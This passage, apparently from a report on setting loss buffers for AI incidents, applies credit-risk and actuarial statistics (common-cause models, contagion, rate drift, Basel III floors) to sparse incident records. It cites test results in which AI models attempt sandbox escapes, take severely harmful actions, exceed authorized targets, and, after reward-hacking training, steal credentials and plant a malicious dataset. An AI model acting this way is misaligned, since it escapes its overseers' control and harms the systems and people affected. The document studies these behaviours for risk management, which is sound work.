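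When the causes are unknown, the operator can model incident counts as overdispersed, meaning that their variance exceeds their mean. One way is to draw a new incident rate for each month or quarter from a gamma distribution, which gives a negative binomial count for each period. The negative binomial appeared earlier because the operator didn't know a fixed rate. Here the rate itself changes between periods, so a longer record measures the variation more precisely but doesn't remove it.

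This repair requires counts from many periods. With 12 periods, the variance must be about 1.8 times the mean for Fisher's test to reject independence at the usual 5% level. With 58 periods, as in the credit data, 1.3 times is enough. The test is also unreliable when most periods have no incidents, as would be the case for an operator that has had only three.

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other safety-critical systems use common-cause models, which describe a fault and its consequences separately. Faults occur at some rate, each fault exposes a number of runs, and each exposed run causes harm with probability p. Suppose there are 0.3 faults a year and each exposes ten runs. The first two rows below use Anthropic's replication rates for p.

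| Faults per year | Chance that an exposed run causes harm | Years with at least one harmful run | 99.9% number of harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 26% | 26 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 25% | 11 |
| 0.15 | 80% | 14% | 19 |

Switching to a better-behaved model cuts the buffer by more than half but hardly changes how often something goes wrong, because at least one of ten exposed runs will probably still cause harm. Halving the number of faults nearly halves the number of bad years but reduces the buffer by less than switching models does. The buffer of 11 in the second row is calculated by treating the ten runs as deciding independently once the fault has occurred. If they all act alike because they use the same model on the same task, the buffer rises to 20.

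A common-cause model can use much more data than an incident record contains. An audit can find open connections even if no model has misused them, so an operator that has seen only a few incidents may have found dozens of faults. The operator can then use logs to count the runs each fault exposed, and replication to estimate p. For most AI operators, the common-cause model looks like the best of the four repairs.

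For contagion, the operator needs a self-exciting process such as the one Lando and Nielsen used. A common version sets the incident rate at time t to

λ(t) = μ + Σ a × e^(−d(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the rate of incidents that start on their own and the sum runs over all earlier incidents, at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the rate by a, and the effect fades at speed d. On average, an incident directly triggers b = a/d others. Those can trigger more, so each incident that starts on its own leads to a total of 1/(1 − b) incidents, including itself. If b is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite.

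If b = 0.5, the average chain has two incidents. We again expect three incidents a year, half of which start on their own. Counting every incident in the chains that start in the year, the 99.9% number is 25. It would be only 12 if every chain had exactly two incidents. Occasional long chains cause the difference, so the average chain length is not enough to calculate this number.

Estimating a self-exciting model from dates alone takes many precisely timed events. Financial markets can supply them. Persia's *Financial Contagion as a Self-Exciting Point Process*, for example, uses extreme daily losses in funds that track sectors of the US stock market. An AI operator will rarely have enough incidents, but it can trace messages and shared files in its logs to see which agent influenced which, and estimate b from the average number of other agents each agent drew in.

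Which controls will work also depends on which of the last two models is correct. If incidents spread from agent to agent, cutting off communication lowers b, and stopping the first agents early can prevent most of the harm. Neither step does much against a shared fault, because the affected runs can all cause harm separately before anyone notices the first incident.

### Signs that incidents are not independent

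Concentration is the easiest sign to check. The operator compares each vendor's, tool's or model version's share of the incidents with its share of the activity. Timing can also help if the operator measures time in units of exposure, as Das and colleagues did with their adjusted clock, so that a busy month doesn't look like a cluster. If three incidents in a year are independent and activity is spread evenly, the chance that all three fall in the same month is 1 in 144. The chance that at least two do is 24%, so two incidents in the same month are only weak evidence of a shared cause.

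Rerunning the same task under the same conditions gives stronger evidence. If the incident was a one-off slip, it should almost never recur. A recurrence rate of 80%, or even 30%, means the conditions made the harm likely, so every other run under those conditions needs checking.

Forecast errors can also reveal that a model is missing a shared condition. When Duffie and colleagues left out the hidden factor, the errors tended to stay on the same side for several years. Defaults exceeded the forecasts from 2000 to 2003 and fell below them in the mid-1990s. An operator whose incident counts are repeatedly above its forecasts, or repeatedly below them, should suspect the same problem. A count above the model's 99.9% level is reason enough to re-examine the model at once, because underestimated clustering is a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-thousand year.

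None of these signs can appear in a record with no incidents. The operator can still list the components its systems share, such as a model, an outside vendor or a network setting, and work out how many runs each one would expose if it failed.

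## When the systems change faster than the record grows

An operator that has worked out which incidents share a cause still assumes that next year's incidents will come from the same process as the recorded ones. Credit models depend on a specific form of this assumption, which is that the factor structure is stable. This means that the same few factors, with the same loadings, are at work in the recorded years and in the year ahead. A loading is how strongly a borrower responds to a factor, and in Vasicek's formula the correlation ρ determines each borrower's loading on the common factor. The economy can still swing between boom and recession, but borrowers have to respond to it in the same way as before.

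If a model assumes a constant incident rate, each extra year of data narrows the posterior, even if the rate has changed. Suppose an operator's systems cause one incident a year for nine years. A new generation of agents then raises the true rate to five a year, and the tenth year has five incidents. With 14 incidents in ten years, the Jeffreys prior gives a 95% range for the rate of 0.8 to 2.3 a year, which excludes the true rate. The 99.9% buffer for the next year is 7 incidents, but at the true rate, incidents would exceed it in 13% of years. If the operator knew the rate was five, it would hold a buffer of 13. If it used only the tenth year's data, it would hold 20, which is more than necessary but errs on the safe side.

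### Small errors in a stable world, large ones in 2007

In *Modelling and calibration errors in measures of portfolio credit risk*, Tarashev and Zhu (2007) measured which mistakes in the single-factor model matter most. They took estimated default probabilities and correlations for 10,891 companies, treated them as the truth, and simulated 3,000 portfolios of 1,000 loans each. The correlations came from a model with 120 factors. The average portfolio needed capital of 3.31 cents per dollar above its expected loss. Tarashev and Zhu then simplified the model one step at a time.

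| Simplification | Change in capital |
|---|---|
| One common factor instead of 120 | −1% |
| Each loan a negligible share of the portfolio | −5% |
| The same loading for every borrower | +12% |
| An average correlation of 12% instead of 9.8% | +18% |

Replacing 120 factors with one hardly mattered, because a well-chosen single factor reproduced most of the correlation pattern. Errors in the level of correlation mattered far more, with each percentage point changing capital by about 8%. A bank that used 6%, which is within the range of common rules of thumb, would have held 32% too little capital. Even a bank that estimated correlations from ten years of monthly data could easily misjudge its capital by 30%, or by 45% with five years of data.

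Tarashev and Zhu calculated these errors for a world that doesn't change, drawing each bank's data from the same correlations that determined its future losses. They warn that structural changes in credit markets would make past data less useful, but don't estimate by how much.

Their paper appeared in June 2007, as the market for structured credit was starting to fail. Structured credit securities divide the payments from a pool of loans into layers. The junior layers absorb the first losses, so a senior layer loses money only if a large share of the pool defaults. Rating agencies and banks had estimated that risk largely from years when US house prices were rising. Borrowers in trouble could sell or refinance, so defaults were rare and seemed to be local problems. When prices fell across the country, many more borrowers defaulted at the same time. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission,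 set up by the US Congress, later found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

Vasicek's formula shows how changing two inputs can do this. One example is a senior layer that loses money only if more than 20% of a very large pool defaults.

| Default probability | Correlation | Chance that the senior layer loses money |
|---|---|---|
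| 5% | 5% | about 1 in 9,000 |
| 10% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 20% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 20% | 12% |

These inputs are invented. Poor incentives and careless lending also contributed to the real losses. But the failure supports Tarashev and Zhu's finding that input values matter greatly, and it shows that sampling error can be the smaller part of the problem. More data from the years of rising prices would only have made investors more confident in the wrong values.

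### How fast AI systems change

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do software tasks that an AI completes half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January 2026 forecast of a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, which she based mainly on the trend since 2019. She had put a 20% chance on more than about 40 hours. By early March she considered the forecast much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, compared with about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier.

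METR updated its measurements in November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, so an operator's one-year record mixes incidents from agents doing very different work.

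The exact figures are uncertain, partly because few long tasks are available for testing. Cotra gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its test set in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took humans eight hours or more. Equal multiples of task length also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An operator can't convert a time horizon into an incident rate, but such fast growth is a good reason to doubt that last year's rate still applies.

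The pace of AI progress may be changing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR report on Anthropic that found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Operators also change their systems because of incidents. After its four incidents, Anthropic strengthened its monitoring, hardened its test environments, and set requirements for outside partners that run models without the usual safeguards. It believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. If the fixes work, the conditions behind the recorded incidents no longer exist.

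Trout and colleagues point out that actuarial models need loss distributions that are stable or change gradually, and that a customer's AI risk can change materially before its insurance policy comes up for renewal. But fast turnover also speeds up learning. They estimate that a cycle of development, deployment and learning from use takes about 8 months for AI agents, compared with 10 years for cars and 50 for nuclear plants.

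### Newer models can be safer or more dangerous

Anthropic's replication of its incidents shows how much rates can differ between models. For the hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope, Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious software package. In a second scenario, the model could finish a coding task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in.

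| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions and tried to escape clearly less often than Mythos 5. Compared with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, they tried to escape far less often but took severely harmful actions more often. Anthropic cautions that these tests may not rank its models precisely, because the results depend on details of the automated auditor that builds each scenario. It also warns that the rates of severely harmful actions are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behavior.

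Suppose an operator had three incidents with an older model and is switching to Mythos 5.1. It assumes that its incident rate will change in proportion to the models' rates of severely harmful actions. If the old model was Mythos 5, the incident rate falls by 60% and the 99.9% buffer falls from 16 incidents to 8. If it was Opus 4.7, the incident rate rises by 50% and the buffer rises to 22. Anthropic's own four incidents involved four different models, so it can't update its record with a single ratio.

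OpenAI reports an even larger improvement on a test it built after the Hugging Face attack. Faced with a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is good evidence of progress on this behavior, but an operator can't assume that every other kind of incident has become rarer too.

### Giving old incidents less weight

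The simplest repair is to discount old data. If the operator gives its record a weight w between 0 and 1, the update becomes

prior (a, b) → posterior (a + wn, b + wE)

With a weight of one half, three incidents in one unit of exposure count as one and a half incidents in half a unit. The recorded rate is still three per unit, but the operator has less evidence for it. With the Jeffreys prior and one unit of exposure ahead, the 99.9% buffers are:

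| Incidents recorded | Full weight | Half weight | Quarter weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 13 | 24 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 | 33 |
| 10 | 29 | 36 | 49 |

An operator can also discount older data gradually, by halving the weight of each year's data every year. With steady exposure, the weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on never add up to more than two years of data, so the posterior can't keep narrowing indefinitely. For the operator whose rate jumped from one to five in the tenth year, this raises the buffer from 7 to 13, which happens to equal the buffer needed for a known rate of five.

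Discounting assumes that the old record is still about right on average and that the next system could be either better or worse. It won't raise the estimated rate even if the operator knows that new agents are more dangerous. Discounting also makes a good record count for less, so an operator with a stable system and no incidents would hold 13 instead of 8 for no benefit.

### Letting the rate drift

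To use a drift model, the operator must state how far the rate might move. Suppose that between the recorded year and the next, the rate is equally likely to halve, stay the same or double. After three incidents, averaging the three predictive distributions gives a buffer of 25. The possible doubling accounts for nearly all of the increase. If a second such change occurs before the period the buffer must cover, the buffer rises to 40. An operator that reserves money two model generations ahead therefore needs much more than one that recalculates after each release.

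When the incident rate drifts, each period's rate starts from the previous value, so recent periods are more informative than old ones. Incidents can also bunch together because the rate varies between months or quarters without drifting. Each period's rate is then a new draw from the same distribution, so old periods are as informative as recent ones.

An operator can also choose the discount based on how much it expects the incident rate to drift. After three incidents, halving the weight of the record raises the relative spread of the posterior from 53% to 71%. A random change in the rate with a typical size of about 40% would have the same effect. An operator that expects a new model to change the rate by more than this should give the old record less than half weight.

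The drift model assumes that the next change will be about as large as the operator expects, and three incidents are too few to confirm that. Changes in test results between earlier models are better evidence. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 differed by nearly a factor of four on Anthropic's measure of severely harmful actions, so allowing only for a doubling could be too optimistic.

### When the rate changes on a known date

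A change-point model assumes that incidents occur at one constant rate up to some date and at a different constant rate afterwards. If an operator switched AI models halfway through a year with three incidents, the buffer for the next year depends on when the incidents happened and whether the switch changed the rate.

| What the operator assumes | 99.9% buffer |
|---|---|
| The switch changed nothing | 16 |
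| The switch reset the rate, and all three incidents came before it | 13 |
| The switch reset the rate, and all three incidents came after it | 28 |

If all three incidents came before the switch, the buffer falls only slightly, because the operator has just half a year of experience with the new model. The incidents also provide little evidence about whether the rate changed, because even with a constant rate, the chance that all three would fall in the first half of the year is 1 in 8. With ten incidents, the chance would be 1 in 1,024.

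Statistical methods can also search for unknown dates of change, but they need much more data. Abraham and colleagues studied 75 self-driving incidents over 128 months using a hidden Markov model, in which risk moves back and forth between a fixed number of states. They chose six states to match their six phases of risk, and say the data are too sparse to select the number by formal statistical methods. For deepfakes, they used a method that looks for lasting changes. They conclude that such models can't determine the level of risk on their own and should inform a panel of experts.

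An AI operator has an advantage here because it knows when it changed a model, tool or safeguard, and it should record those dates with its incidents. But a change-point model assumes that the latest incident rate will last through the year ahead, which is doubtful if another model will arrive in a few months.

### Replacing a system with one believed to be better

Engineers often argue that a replacement is at least as safe as the old system, so the old system's record counts as evidence that the replacement is safe. Zhao and colleagues used the example of self-driving cars in a second city to show that even a small doubt about such a claim greatly increases the evidence needed. The same doubt also has a large effect on a loss buffer.

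Suppose an operator has had three incidents with its old system. It believes the new system has the same incident rate, but allows for some chance that the rate is three times as high.

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | 99.9% buffer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16 |
| 99% | 20 |
| 90% | 30 |
| 0% | 41 |

If the operator is 90% confident that the new system is not worse, the buffer would still be 30 even if the system caused no incidents at all in that case. The 10% chance that it is worse is a hundred times the 0.1% target, so that chance determines the buffer, and evidence that the system is probably much better doesn't reduce it. The operator can reduce the buffer only by becoming more confident that the system is not worse, or by showing that it can't be as much as three times worse.

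This argument depends on an upper limit on how much worse the new system could be. Without one, no finite buffer would cover the worst case. Test results can help set the limit if the tests cover the conditions the system will meet in use.

### What forecast errors can reveal

An operator can check whether an old record still applies by writing down the predictive distribution it implies before each period, then comparing that distribution with what happens. After three incidents in a year, the Jeffreys forecast gives an 8.8% chance of no incidents in the next year, so one quiet year is weak evidence of improvement. The chance is 2.1% for two quiet years in a row and 0.8% for three, but by then the operator will probably have replaced its models several times.

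A large increase can show up sooner. Under the same forecast, five or more incidents in the next quarter have a 0.7% chance. But if the true rate had tripled from three to nine a year, the operator would see that many in the first quarter only 8% of the time. For the full year, the forecast gives eleven or more incidents a 1.9% chance, compared with 29% at a true rate of nine. The check therefore misses many serious changes, and a count within the expected range is poor evidence that nothing has changed.

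The operator can also use forecast errors to choose a discount. It makes forecasts with several weights and compares how probable each one made the actual count. If twelve incidents follow the first three, the quarter-weight forecast gave that outcome a probability of 1.9%, compared with 0.45% at full weight, which favors the lower weight by about four to one. If three incidents follow, the full-weight forecast did better, at 16% compared with 10%. One ordinary year isn't enough to choose a weight, but several years of comparisons might be.

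If forecasts start to miss in the same direction soon after a release, that suggests the release changed the incident rate. If counts are sometimes far above the forecasts and sometimes far below, with no link to releases, shared causes are a more likely explanation.

Tests can detect a change in behavior much faster than incident counts can. With 150 runs per model, Anthropic could easily distinguish a harmful-action rate of 82% from one of 33%. An operator should therefore test each new model on the scenarios from its past incidents before deployment. If the results change a lot, it should revise its estimated incident rate without waiting for more incidents.

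### When the next incident is of a new kind

Every correction so far adjusts the estimated rate of incidents that resemble the recorded ones, so none can reveal a kind of incident that has never occurred. If an operator's only recorded incidents are agents deleting files by mistake, halving or doubling the weight of those incidents won't help the operator estimate the risk of agents stealing passwords.

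Anthropic tested models on a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, in which a model had to steal administrator credentials, upload a malicious dataset and use a leaked access token to read private data. None of the eight production models tested carried out the attack in any run. Anthropic had also deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. An operator that looked only at the production models would have had no sign that a change in training could have this effect.

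It isn't always clear whether an incident is a new kind. Anthropic says its four incidents were more severe cases of known problems, not a new type of misalignment. Yet it did not anticipate them in its pre-release tests, because it had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. An operator might be more likely to have had these incidents on its list if it classified incidents by the model's underlying flaw rather than by the harm done.

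The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next incident will be of a kind not yet seen. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents. If four of an operator's ten incidents are each the only one of their kind, the estimate is 40%. With three incidents, it is 100% if they are all different and 0% if they are all alike, and neither figure is believable. Even with more data, the estimate assumes that future incidents come from the same mix as past ones, and a new model or tool can change that mix. To allow for new kinds of loss, the operator has to add an amount based on written scenarios to the buffer calculated from the reweighted record.

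## Deciding whether the calculated figure should set the buffer

An operator's risk officer must choose an amount for next year's loss buffer and defend it. The operator has recorded three incidents, which cost $3 million in total. From that record, the predictive calculation puts the 99.9% buffer at $88.5 million, while the plug-in calculation puts it at $14.6 million. At a 99% confidence level, the predictive figure would be about $36 million.

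The officer could set the buffer at the predictive figure without adjusting it, or treat the figure as a minimum that judgement may raise but never lower. The officer could also base the buffer on fixed floors and written scenarios, and use the calculated figure only as background information.

### What speaks for each rule

The best argument for using the calculated figure as the buffer is coverage. A predictive buffer fails about as often as its confidence level implies, while a plug-in buffer based on three losses fails far more often. The predictive buffer has this failure rate only if the officer follows the calculation every time. If the officer trims the buffer whenever it looks too high, it will fail more often, and nobody can work out how much more.

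The rule also requires a larger buffer when the operator is unsure of its average loss. If the operator knew that the average was exactly $1 million, its buffer would be $19.9 million instead of $88.5 million. If holding capital costs 10% a year, the difference costs the operator almost $7 million a year. That is a good reason to pool loss records with other companies, or to pay someone to investigate what past incidents cost. Better evidence might show that the average is higher than $1 million, which the operator should also want to know.

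Using the figure as a minimum makes sense because most of what the calculation leaves out, including undetected incidents, shared causes and new kinds of failure, would raise the buffer. A minimum also stops people from arguing the number down after a quiet year. The drawback is that holding $88.5 million at 10% costs about $8.9 million a year, while the average yearly loss under the predictive distribution is only $5.3 million, and every addition to the buffer widens that gap.

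Fixed floors and scenarios are most attractive when the calculation doesn't produce a usable figure. With a heavy tail, the figure calculated from three losses was $104 billion or $51 quadrillion, depending on the prior. No board can discuss those numbers usefully. Engineers, lawyers and underwriters all know something about what would happen if an AI agent shut down a hospital group's computers, so a board can discuss that scenario instead.

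The US Federal Reserve estimates what each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession and bases part of that bank's capital requirement on the estimate. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board voted 6–1 in September to seek public comment on its scenarios and models every year, and to average results over two years. The averaging is meant to make requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). An AI operator should be wary of copying the averaging. If a new model raises the scenario loss from $50 million to $150 million, a two-year average gives $100 million, which is a third too little in the new model's first year.

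### Four objections to letting the figure decide

With few incidents, the prior can determine the answer. Giving an engineer's belief the weight of two imaginary incidents cut one buffer from 16 incidents to 8, so an operator that let the calculated figure set that buffer would be letting the engineer set it. A defender of the calculation can reply that every rule contains a prior. A fixed floor of $50 million also reflects a belief about how often losses happen and how large they are, but nobody has written that belief down, so nobody can change it and see how the buffer changes. This reply holds for incident counts once a few incidents have occurred, because the usual priors then give buffers of 16 or 17 incidents, but it fails for heavy-tailed loss sizes, where the usual priors give very different results.

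The second complaint is false precision, since $88.5 million looks like a measurement. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found the same fault in many of the inputs an operator might use. It reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of model behavior. In 79% of them, the main or only result was the proportion of passes and failures, and just 36 distinguished between levels of harm.

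In their data, an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so its failure rates differ by a factor of about seven. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying each failure rate by how often users make such requests. Sexual requests are far more common, so the weighted rates differ by a factor of about 800. An operator that fed the raw failure rates into a loss model would get a precise figure that doesn't account for how often users make each kind of request.

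Propagating uncertainty reduces false precision by replacing a single estimate with a range, but it covers only the uncertainties that appear as parameters in the model. The officer should report the result as "about $90 million if losses are exponential" and put the 99% figure next to it, so the board can see that its choice of confidence level changes the buffer by a factor of 2.4.

The objection that operators could game the calculation is harder to answer. An operator could lower its buffer by counting individual runs where it should count pairs, or by describing a large loss as an ordinary business dispute. In the worked case, keeping a $10 million second-year loss off the record would reduce the required capital by $83 million.

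An operator could also pad its record with minor incidents, since a small loss can lower the buffer more than a year without incidents does. Operators therefore have an incentive to collect data that look good. An operator that never looks for incidents also gains if the calculation assumes that every incident is detected.

Most of these tricks depend on making choices after seeing the results. The operator can fix the prior, the definition of an incident and the smallest loss that counts before the year begins, and put someone whose pay doesn't depend on the buffer in charge of the record. It can also include uncertain detection in the model, so that a record with no incidents is treated as weak evidence of low risk unless somebody has tested the monitoring. These precautions would probably be enough inside one company, but they are weaker when a company reports to a regulator that can't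 see its logs.

The last objection concerns harm that money can't repair, such as a death. A reserve is no substitute for preventing such harm, and a short record can't show that it is rare enough. After one unit of exposure without a fatal incident, the Jeffreys prior gives a 29% chance of at least one in the next unit. To bring that chance down to 1%, the operator would need a record without fatal incidents about 49 times as long as the period ahead, or about 500 times as long for 0.1%.

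The calculation is still useful here as a warning. If the chance of a death is too high even under the most optimistic prior anyone can defend, the operator should stop. But a low figure doesn't justify going ahead, because with so short a record, the figure is low only if the prior already put the chance low.

### Why bank regulators cut back on internal models

Banking regulators relied on banks' own models for years, then partly abandoned them. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) explains why. Banks calculate their minimum capital from risk-weighted assets, in which riskier loans count for more. Studies had found that these totals varied between banks by more than the riskiness of their loans could explain. Banks also had an incentive to understate their risks, and some assets, including loans that rarely default, could not be modelled reliably.

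Regulators retreated furthest from banks' internal models in operational risk. Banks with approval had been able to use their own frequency-and-severity models, the same kind that produced the $88.5 million figure. The Committee found that capital had failed to cover some banks' losses in the financial crisis, and that internal models were poor at predicting sources of loss such as fines for misconduct. According to the Open Risk Manual, the Committee had also concluded in 2016 that the models' complexity and the wide range of modelling practices made results hard to compare.

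A single formula replaced all the earlier methods. Operational-risk capital is now a business component (BIC), which rises with a bank's income, times a loss multiplier:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

where LC is 15 times the bank's average yearly loss over the past ten years. If LC equals BIC, the multiplier is 1. If losses are twice as high, it rises only to 1.24, and if the bank has had no losses, it falls only to 0.54. A clean record therefore saves a bank less than half of its capital. The predictive buffer for incident counts behaves much the same way, at 8 incidents after an empty record and 16 after three.

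Some specialists thought the formula was a poor replacement for banks' internal models. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope tested the 2016 version in *Comments on the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision proposal* and found that it did not respond properly to changes in a bank's risks. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) argued in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* for keeping internal models and standardizing how banks build them. *Standardized Measurement Approach (SMA) vs Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2025) adds that the formula can be unstable and that it can be superadditive, meaning a merged bank may need more capital than its parts did combined.

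ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* reports that British regulators will fix the multiplier at 1 from January 2027, partly because capital under the full formula rises more slowly than losses do. A British bank's own loss history will then have no effect on this requirement. The Swiss version, in force since January 2025, keeps a multiplier based on the bank's losses.

For credit risk, the Basel Committee made a more limited change. Its *Reducing variation in credit risk-weighted assets* (2016) proposed removing internal models where banks could not estimate the inputs reliably enough. Banking Day's *Basel Committee to limit use of IRB* quotes the reasoning that banks need more observations when defaults are rarer.

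The final rules were less strict than the proposal. Banks can no longer use the advanced approach for loans to financial institutions and to companies in groups with revenues above €500 million, or internal models for shares. But for those loans they may still estimate the default probability, which the Committee had called hard to estimate, while supervisors set the loss per default. The probability now has a floor, which for company loans is 0.05%. That is below even the 50% confidence bound of 0.09% that Pluto and Tasche calculated for 800 borrowers without a default. The floor stops a bank from using zero, but it does not compensate for a short record.

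An output floor keeps a bank's total risk-weighted assets from internal models at or above 72.5% of what the standard approaches give, so modelling can lower that total by at most 27.5%. There was reason to be suspicious of the models. The trade paper Investment Executive reported that an earlier Committee review had found that some estimates in banks' credit models lacked empirical support. *Risk.net*'s *BIS renews claims of capital 'gaming'* describes a study in which modelled capital requirements for identical portfolios differed by up to 4%.

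An AI operator could adopt the output floor. Suppose an outside body runs the standard calculation, with the Jeffreys prior and exponential losses, and gets $88.5 million. The operator may then use its own prior and loss model, but its buffer can't fall below 72.5% of that figure, or about $64 million. An operator that knows its systems well can still hold a smaller buffer than the standard one, but an optimistic engineer can no longer halve it.

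By late 2026, most of the Committee's members had adopted these rules. The Basel Committee (2025) reported that the credit and operational-risk standards and the output floor were in effect in around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions. MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026) reports that about 75% had implemented the outstanding Basel III standards as a whole or would shortly. The UK's rules start on January 1, 2027, and PillarIQ's *Basel 3.1* says the UK output floor will phase in until 2030.

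The United States still has not finished its Basel III rules. Regulators withdrew their 2023 proposal and issued new ones in March 2026 (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The new version had no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress that the Fed expected to finish shortly, but she gave no date (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026).

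This history is weaker evidence against propagating uncertainty than it first appears. The Committee says internal models should measure risk more accurately than standard approaches do. It objected largely to who chose the inputs and to whether outsiders could compare the results. Banks also typically ignored parameter uncertainty in their operational-risk models, so regulators were mostly rejecting plug-in calculations by people who stood to gain from a low answer. But the point about rare defaults still applies fully, because banks had far more data than an operator with three incidents, and regulators still judged some of their inputs too unreliable to use.

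### Mehta's proposal for AI safety buffers

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes Basel-style buffers for the models that AI companies use internally. They consist of controls, testing and audits instead of money. A score called Effective Compute-at-Risk largely determines how strict they are:

score = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning how many systems and users it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models, respectively.

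Mehta gives the example of an invented research agent with C at 3 × 10^26 operations. Its autonomy is 0.70, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.85, and its reach is 0.15, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.25. The best estimates give a score of 3.15 × 10^25. Mehta bases the buffer on the upper ends of both intervals, which give a score of 6.4 × 10^25. This moves the agent into the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25.

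Setting both factors at their upper ends repeats the mistake of stacking extremes, because two independent estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. Mehta attaches no confidence level to the intervals. If each is a 90% range and the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, we can combine them on a logarithmic scale. The upper end is 1.21 times the best estimate for autonomy and 1.67 times for reach:

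| Method | Multiplier | Score (× 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 1 | 3.15 |
| Errors combined, 95% bound | exp(√(0.194² + 0.511²)) = 1.73 | 5.4 |
| Both upper ends | 1.21 × 1.67 = 2.02 | 6.4 |

The true score would exceed 6.4 only about 1.7% of the time, whereas each factor would exceed its upper end 5% of the time. In this example the agent falls in the strictest tier either way, though a 90% bound would be 4.8, which would put it outside that tier. The overshoot grows quickly with more factors. If five factors could each be 1.5 times their best estimate, stacking the upper ends multiplies the score by 7.6, while combining the errors multiplies it by 2.5.

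Mehta intends the rule to penalize opacity. The agent's autonomy is uncertain because its developer only partly disclosed which tools it can use. If the developer disclosed everything and the autonomy factor settled at exactly 0.70, the score would fall from 6.4 to 5.25 under Mehta's rule. Under the combined bound it would fall only from 5.4 to 5.25, because most of that bound's margin comes from the larger uncertainty about reach. Stacking therefore rewards disclosure of even the minor factors, which a correct risk estimate does not do.

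That is a real advantage, and a regulator could reasonably choose it. It should then publish 5.4 as the risk estimate and the remaining 1.0 as a surcharge for secrecy, so that readers don't mistake the surcharge for part of the estimated risk. The surcharge is fair only for facts that the developer could reveal. Disclosing the tools would still leave this agent in the strictest tier, since 5.25 is above 5, although Mehta attributes its placement there to partial disclosure. To move it out of that tier, the developer would also have to show that the agent's reach is below about 0.24.

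Two other measures tighten the controls further. One counts hours of adversarial testing, giving less weight to testers who are less independent or have less access to the model. The agent's 1,680 hours count as 588, but 1,000 are required. A fully independent institute with full access could close the gap in 412 hours, but in the example its access is limited, so it would need 1,030. The other measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The agent scores 0.62, below the required 0.75. As a result, the developer has to isolate the agent's network, suspend its ability to change production software, stop adding users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation.

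The scheme's weakness is that nobody can check its coverage. A loss buffer fails when losses exceed it, and we can count how often that happens, but we can't test a score in weighted computing operations that way. Mehta calls the thresholds illustrative, wants pilot exercises to calibrate them, and admits that the framework could look rigorous without the conditions that make bank ratios work. To limit gaming, Mehta suggests standard tables for assigning the factors, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and outside audits. All three would also help with a calculated loss buffer.

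### Money or controls

A reserve can pay for damage from any cause, even a kind nobody imagined, whereas a control blocks only the routes to harm its designers thought of. But a control can prevent the harm, and it often pays for itself. In the worked case, preventing half of all incidents cut the buffer from $88 million to $53 million. At a capital cost of 10%, that saves $3.5 million a year, and expected losses fall by another $2.6 million a year. Such a control is therefore worth about $6 million a year to the operator, before counting the harm it prevents to other people.

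Insurance lets many operators share the cost of a reserve, and Leung and colleagues list six conditions for it to work. Losses should be random, possible to estimate, independent and limited in size. The premium has to suit both sides, and the policyholder must not cause the loss deliberately or grow careless because of the cover. These conditions are also a good guide to where a quantile is useful, since the calculation assumes most of them.

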